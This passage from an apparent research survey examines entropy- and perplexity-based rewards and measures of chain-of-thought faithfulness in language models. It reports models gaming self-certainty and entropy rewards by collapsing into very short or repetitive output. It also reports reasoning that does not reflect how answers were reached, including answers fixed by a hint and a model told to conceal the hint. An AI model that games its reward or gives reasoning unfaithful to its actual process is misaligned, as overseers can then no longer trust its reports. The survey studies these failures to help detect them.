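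*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested five rewards that need no correct answers by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each and tuning the settings for each. It found that such rewards eventually lead to collapse whatever the settings.

- Rewarding the probability of the whole trace made the traces very short, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1.
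- Rewarding low average entropy made them repetitive, because padding a trace with predictable text lowers the average.
- Self-certainty and agreement with the majority answer degraded most slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data.

The first two failures follow from the difference between totals and averages. Suppose a real solution has 200 tokens with a mean NLL of 0.3, for a total of 60, and a bare guess has 10 tokens with a mean of 1.0, for a total of 10. The guess scores better if the reward is for a low total, while the solution scores better if it is for a low average. But adding hundreds of repetitive tokens to the end of the solution would improve its average further, as with the loops in the previous section.

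*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that after a few updates to lower entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the same character in reply to every prompt. Its self-scored perplexity would then be close to 1, the lowest possible value. The paper's proposed method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the reward instead, and it improved performance without this collapse.

Self-certainty can also fail as a reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested several rewards for certainty on programming problems and compared them with the external rewards in the usual form of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm described earlier. The certainty rewards gave a useful signal early in training and then failed.

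| Measure | Step 10 | Step 100, certainty rewards | Step 100, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Entropy fell by at least 80% under the certainty rewards, and the models stopped writing out the long reasoning that hard problems need. Someone who saw only the entropy figure, or the corresponding perplexity, might wrongly conclude that the reasoning had become far more orderly.

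The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for low entropy to be an informative reward. The model must already give a useful share of its probability to good solutions, and it must tend to be more confident when it is correct on the problems in question. The second condition, which this section examines, holds for some models and problems but not others. Training can also undermine it, because if a model learns to be confident about everything, its confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Several methods in the survey avoid relying on this condition by using entropy or confidence only to adjust the training, while an external check decides which answers earn the reward.

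## Predictability and faithfulness

Even when an external check confirms an answer, the model may have reached it without using the reasoning it wrote. Calling the reasoning faithful is a causal claim that it reflects what produced the answer. If that claim is true, changing the reasoning should change the answer to match.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

In the café problem, suppose a model has written "3 × 4 = 12". A researcher replaces the 12 with 15 and lets the model continue. If it answers 10, it used the number in the text. If it still answers 7, it reached that answer some other way, perhaps by working from the question again. The original trace has the same perplexity in both cases, because perplexity depends only on the text the model wrote, not on what it would have done with different text.

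Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, study this distinction in small transformers trained on arithmetic that wraps around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. Each training example has a question, one intermediate step and an answer, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. They define faithfulness in two ways:

- Consistency: for every question, the model writes the correct step and the correct answer. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, this is validity and correctness together.
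- Intervention: the model writes the correct step, and its answer depends only on that step. Wang and colleagues call this dependence stepwise reasoning. The opposite is skip-step reasoning, in which the answer depends only on the question.

If a researcher changes the 18 to 40, a stepwise model answers 21 and a skip-step model still answers 96.

The intervention definition is stricter, because a model can write a perfectly consistent chain as an explanation after the fact. With error-free training data, a stepwise model and a skip-step model could both reach zero loss. They would then write the same chains with the same probabilities, so any perplexity computed on those chains would be the same for both models.

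The transformers trained on error-free data learned stepwise reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simpler rules, since answering from the step takes one operation instead of the two needed to answer from the question. They then replaced some of the intermediate numbers in the training data with random ones. The models stayed faithful up to a critical error rate, above which unfaithfulness rose sharply. This makes sense because steps that are often wrong predict the answer poorly.

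At moderate error rates, a model could start with stepwise reasoning and switch to skip-step reasoning later in training. The entropy of its answers rose temporarily during the switch, when it used both the question and the reasoning step. Entropy was therefore lower in both the faithful stepwise phase and the unfaithful skip-step phase. These were tiny models with a single reasoning step, but they show that answers can be predictable without the reasoning being faithful, even in a very simple setting.

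### Four combinations

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Long division by a model that can't do it in one step | A textbook explanation written after the answer was settled |
| Unpredictable | A free choice that determines the answer | Varied arguments before an answer taken from a hint |

Suppose a model divides 98,413 by 7. It writes that 9 ÷ 7 is 1 remainder 2, 28 ÷ 7 is 4 remainder 0, 4 ÷ 7 is 0 remainder 4, 41 ÷ 7 is 5 remainder 6, and 63 ÷ 7 is 9 remainder 0, which gives 14,059. Once the model has chosen this layout, every line follows from the one before, so perplexity is very low. If a researcher changes "remainder 6" to "remainder 5", a model that relies on its own steps then divides 53 by 7 and answers 14,057 remainder 4.

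A textbook explanation can be predictable without affecting the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from models' reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. One question concerned a man with bladder cancer who develops tinnitus after chemotherapy. Claude Opus wrote that the hearing symptoms point to the drug cisplatin, then described how cisplatin acts on DNA. Removing either step did not change the answer. Across 486 medical questions, removing a single step changed this model's answer less than 2% of the time.

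The explanation is standard pharmacology, so it would probably have low perplexity under a scoring model, although the paper didn't measure this. The test also doesn't prove that the answer came before the explanation, because the question and the other sentences were still there and may have contained enough to reach the same answer. The evidence comes from a single preprint.

A trace can be unpredictable but faithful. Suppose we ask a model to name a prime number between 20 and 40. It writes "I'll take 31" in its reasoning, though 23, 29 and 37 were just as likely. The choice has an entropy of 2 bits, and replacing 31 with 37 in the trace changes the answer to 37.

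Illegible reasoning may be a real example of text that is hard to predict but that the model still uses. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which models did worse without their illegible passages, so they were probably using them, yet legibility barely correlated with accuracy (r = 0.061). However, the experiment measured legibility, not perplexity, and as with language drift, illegible text may be quite predictable to the model that wrote it.

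In the last case, the question includes a note that an expert favours option B. The model discusses cost on one run, fairness on the next and legal precedent on a third, but always chooses B. The traces are hard to predict, and swapping one for another does not change the answer.

### The entropy bound

It seems natural to think that predictable reasoning can't matter much, because it contains little information. There is a theorem behind this intuition. For a question *x*, reasoning *R* and the model's answer *A*,

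$$I(R; A \mid x) = H(R \mid x) - H(R \mid x, A) \le H(R \mid x)$$

The left-hand side is the average number of bits the reasoning adds about the answer beyond the question. It can't exceed the entropy of the whole trace given the question, which equals the average total self-scored NLL. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, prove a similar bound for single steps. They infer that steps with low entropy have little to do with the answer and are potentially redundant.

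The bound holds for the two unpredictable traces. The choice of prime has 2 bits of entropy, all of which are information about the answer. The arguments before option B have far more entropy but carry no information about the answer, which is always B.

Long division shows why a low value doesn't mean that the model doesn't use the reasoning. The trace has almost no entropy, so it adds almost no information beyond the question. The question already determines the answer, and a reader with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the working. But a model that can't do the division in one step needs to write down each remainder to work out the next. Mutual information measures how the reasoning and the answer vary together, so if the model always writes the same trace for a given question, it is zero even if altering a line would change the answer.

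An older experiment comes close to this case. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It solved almost none without written steps for most shifts, and an average of 32% when it decoded one letter per line. When the prompt told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, the benefit disappeared. The model always wrote its most probable token, so there was no randomness in the trace, yet the letters were indispensable. (Its original probabilities were less certain, so self-scored perplexity would not have been close to 1.)

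Li, Zhong and colleagues also tested their inference directly. They had three models write full traces, replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy with a skip marker, and asked for the answer. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. On AIME 2024, it fell by about 7 points for two models and rose by 2 for the third. Removing high-entropy steps instead lowered accuracy immediately.

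This is good evidence that the models didn't need most of the low-entropy steps once the trace was complete, but they may still have needed those steps while writing it. If we delete "3 × 4 = 12" from the café trace and keep "12 − 5 = 7", the answer stays the same, even if the model could not have written the second line without the first. Li, Zhong and colleagues provide better evidence with models trained to insert the skip markers themselves. These models used 35% to 57% fewer tokens without losing accuracy, so after training they didn't need some of the text.

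The sentence-removal test has the same problem. Basu and Chakraborty found that on GSM8K, Kimi-K2.5 was right 2% of the time without reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a step changed only 1.4% of its answers. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning helps but the specific steps don't matter. The remaining steps may have contained the necessary results, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a single step on its own led to the original answer 91% of the time. Perhaps the model was solving the problem again during the test.

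*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that a chain of thought was more effective when it supplied information missing from the problem. Recalling a fact is a different use of written reasoning from carrying out a calculation, and the entropy bound is a poor guide when the reasoning is used for calculation.

### Answer perplexity and information gain

Measuring the perplexity of the answer given the reasoning, as *NOVER* does, gets closer to what the reasoning contributes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, use it to score individual steps. Their measure, PIR, compares the perplexity of the answer *a* with and without step *s<sub>i</sub>*:

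$$\text{PIR}_i = \ln \frac{\text{PPL}(a \mid R \setminus s_i)}{\text{PPL}(a \mid R)}$$

If removing a step raises the answer's perplexity from 1.05 to 2.10, the step scores ln 2, or 0.69. Xiao and colleagues used these scores to shorten training traces. They removed only low-scoring checks, alternative solutions and corrections, and kept every step that advanced the main solution. Models trained on the shorter traces were 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the originals and used 3% to 41% fewer tokens.

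Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, follow the prediction through the trace instead. If *Y* is the correct answer and *X<sub>j</sub>* is the reasoning up to step *j*, the information gain of that step is

$$\text{gain}_j = \ln p(Y \mid X_j) - \ln p(Y \mid X_{j-1})$$

One method uses a separate model, trained to predict the correct answer from the reasoning so far. A step's gain is the increase in the natural log of the probability that this predictor gives the correct answer. One example task is to find 2(*u* + *v*) for *u* = 12 and *v* = 13. If the predictor gives 50 a probability of 0.2 before the addition and 0.9 after it, the addition has a gain of 1.50. Under the method's assumptions, if the model writing the reasoning never learned to perform a necessary step, that step and every step after it have an average gain of zero.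 The gain is therefore useful for finding where reasoning goes wrong without labels for each step.

Both methods need a known answer. *Think or Not?* (2025) describes a version that needs only a list of candidate answers and measures how much each step reduces the entropy over them. A step that makes the model certain of a wrong answer therefore also scores well, so the paper adds a second measure for the correct answer.

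These measures reflect how much the working in long division helps, which trace entropy does not. If a predictor gives the answer, 14,059, a probability of 0.01 from the question alone and 0.99 after the working, the total gain is ln 99, or 4.6 nats, although the working has almost no entropy. The predictor gains from the working because it can't extract everything the question implies. The bound assumes a reader that can, so this gain doesn't contradict it.

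However, the evidence is correlational. A high score means the text helps some model predict the answer, but the model that wrote the text may have reached its answer another way. Xiao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to score traces by DeepSeek-R1, Gemini and QwQ. Ton and colleagues also used a separate predictor, which predicts the correct answer rather than the one the writing model gave. The cisplatin explanation could score well under either method because it contains evidence for the answer, whether or not Claude Opus used that evidence.

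Scoring a trace with the model that wrote it would bring PIR closer to an intervention, since deleting a step changes that model's input. But the deleted step's result may appear elsewhere in the trace, and a less confident answer wouldn't be enough to establish faithfulness. If the model follows its reasoning, replacing 12 with 15 should make 10 the likely answer as well as making 7 less likely. Reasoning can also be unfaithful because it leaves something out, and a smaller model's perplexity was too noisy to identify individual traces with missing steps.

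### Unfaithfulness and entropy

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested the relationship between faithfulness and entropy more directly. They used a language model to work out which earlier steps logically support each later step and the answer. They then measured how much the supporting steps change the model's prediction, and how much the rest of the reasoning changes it further. If these amounts are *D*<sub>2</sub> and *D*<sub>1</sub>,

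$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

A high value means the model's prediction depends heavily on text that doesn't logically support it. To check the measure, the researchers told a model that an expert considered its original answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of its answers on MATH rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, with similar increases on two other benchmarks.

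Answers that were more unfaithful also tended to have higher entropy, with a rank correlation between 0.330 and 0.796 across all the models and benchmarks. The correlation was much weaker for the unfaithfulness of the trace as a whole, as the results for Qwen3-30B show.

| Benchmark | Answer entropy and unfaithfulness of the answer | Answer entropy and unfaithfulness of the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
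| MATH | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.796 | 0.145 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.595 | 0.086 |

The researchers also compared the unfaithfulness of each step with that step's own entropy. The link weakened markedly for steps further from the answer and sometimes reversed. The perplexity of the reasoning tokens therefore excludes the part of the output where entropy was informative.

Some of the link at the answer may come from how the measure works. If the supporting steps already make the model almost certain and the rest of the reasoning agrees with them, *D*<sub>1</sub> and the entropy will both be close to zero. The measure also can't easily detect an answer that the model had settled on from the question alone, because then no part of the reasoning changes the prediction much and the ratio compares two numbers near zero.

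Unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with correct answers. A researcher who filtered traces by accuracy would therefore not reliably get more faithful ones.

### Likely answers that override the steps

The cipher experiments are an early example of an answer departing from the written steps. GPT-4 might decode the letters S, T, A and Z but answer "STAY", which is much more probable than "STAZ". Prabhakar and colleagues compared common words with nonsense strings, using GPT-2 to measure how probable each was. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong after correct steps, or right after incorrect ones, for 100 words of each type.

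| Shift | Correct answer | Correct steps, wrong answer | Incorrect steps, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 places | Common word | 7 of 26 | 34 of 74 |
| 4 places | Nonsense string | 14 of 21 | 1 of 79 |
| 13 places | Common word | 1 of 16 | 55 of 84 |
| 13 places | Nonsense string | 9 of 16 | 19 of 84 |

When the correct answer was nonsense, GPT-4 contradicted its own correct steps more often than not. When the correct answer was made of common words, it also departed from its steps, and in many cases reached the right answer even though the steps were wrong. This happened especially often for a shift of 13, a popular cipher online, which suggests that the model could sometimes decode it from memory.

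An answer like "STAY" has lower perplexity than "STAZ" but is less faithful to the reasoning steps. It still depends partly on them, since three of its four letters come from the reasoning. These results are from a 2023 version of GPT-4 on a single task, so they don't show how often current reasoning models give answers that differ from their steps.

### Judged and measured importance

Readers also find it difficult to tell from the text which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives two similar sentences from one solution to a geometry problem. One says that the model may have made an error in the problem setup, and the other says that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first had no effect on the probability that the model would reach its eventual answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

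To measure this, the researchers had the model continue a trace 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached the original answer. A step's importance is its advantage, *Q* − *V*, where *Q* is the probability of reaching that answer after the step and *V* is the probability before it. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

This measure has a simple connection with predictability. Suppose the model takes a particular step with probability *p*, counting different wordings of the step as one, and *Q*′ is the average probability of reaching the answer after the alternatives. Then *V* = *pQ* + (1 − *p*)*Q*′, and so

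$$Q - V = (1 - p)(Q - Q')$$

A step that the model takes 95% of the time can change the probability by at most 5 points, so it never counts as consequential. In a long division that the model does reliably, every line has an advantage close to zero. Du and colleagues make the same point about a logical expression. A step may be necessary for the right answer but have no advantage, because the model would have written it anyway. Low predictability allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee one, as with the entropy bound.

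They also measured the effect of a hint, using 100 anecdotes in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong. A hint that the author was not in the wrong raised the share of answers taking that view from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The hint clearly fixed many answers in advance. Long division shows, however, that a lack of consequential steps alone doesn't prove that the reasoning was idle.

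Finally, the researchers asked language models to identify the consequential steps from the text. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test were consequential, and guessing would score about 0.02. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong answers, about half the maximum that measurement noise allows. On traces with correct answers, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, although at least 0.51 was possible.
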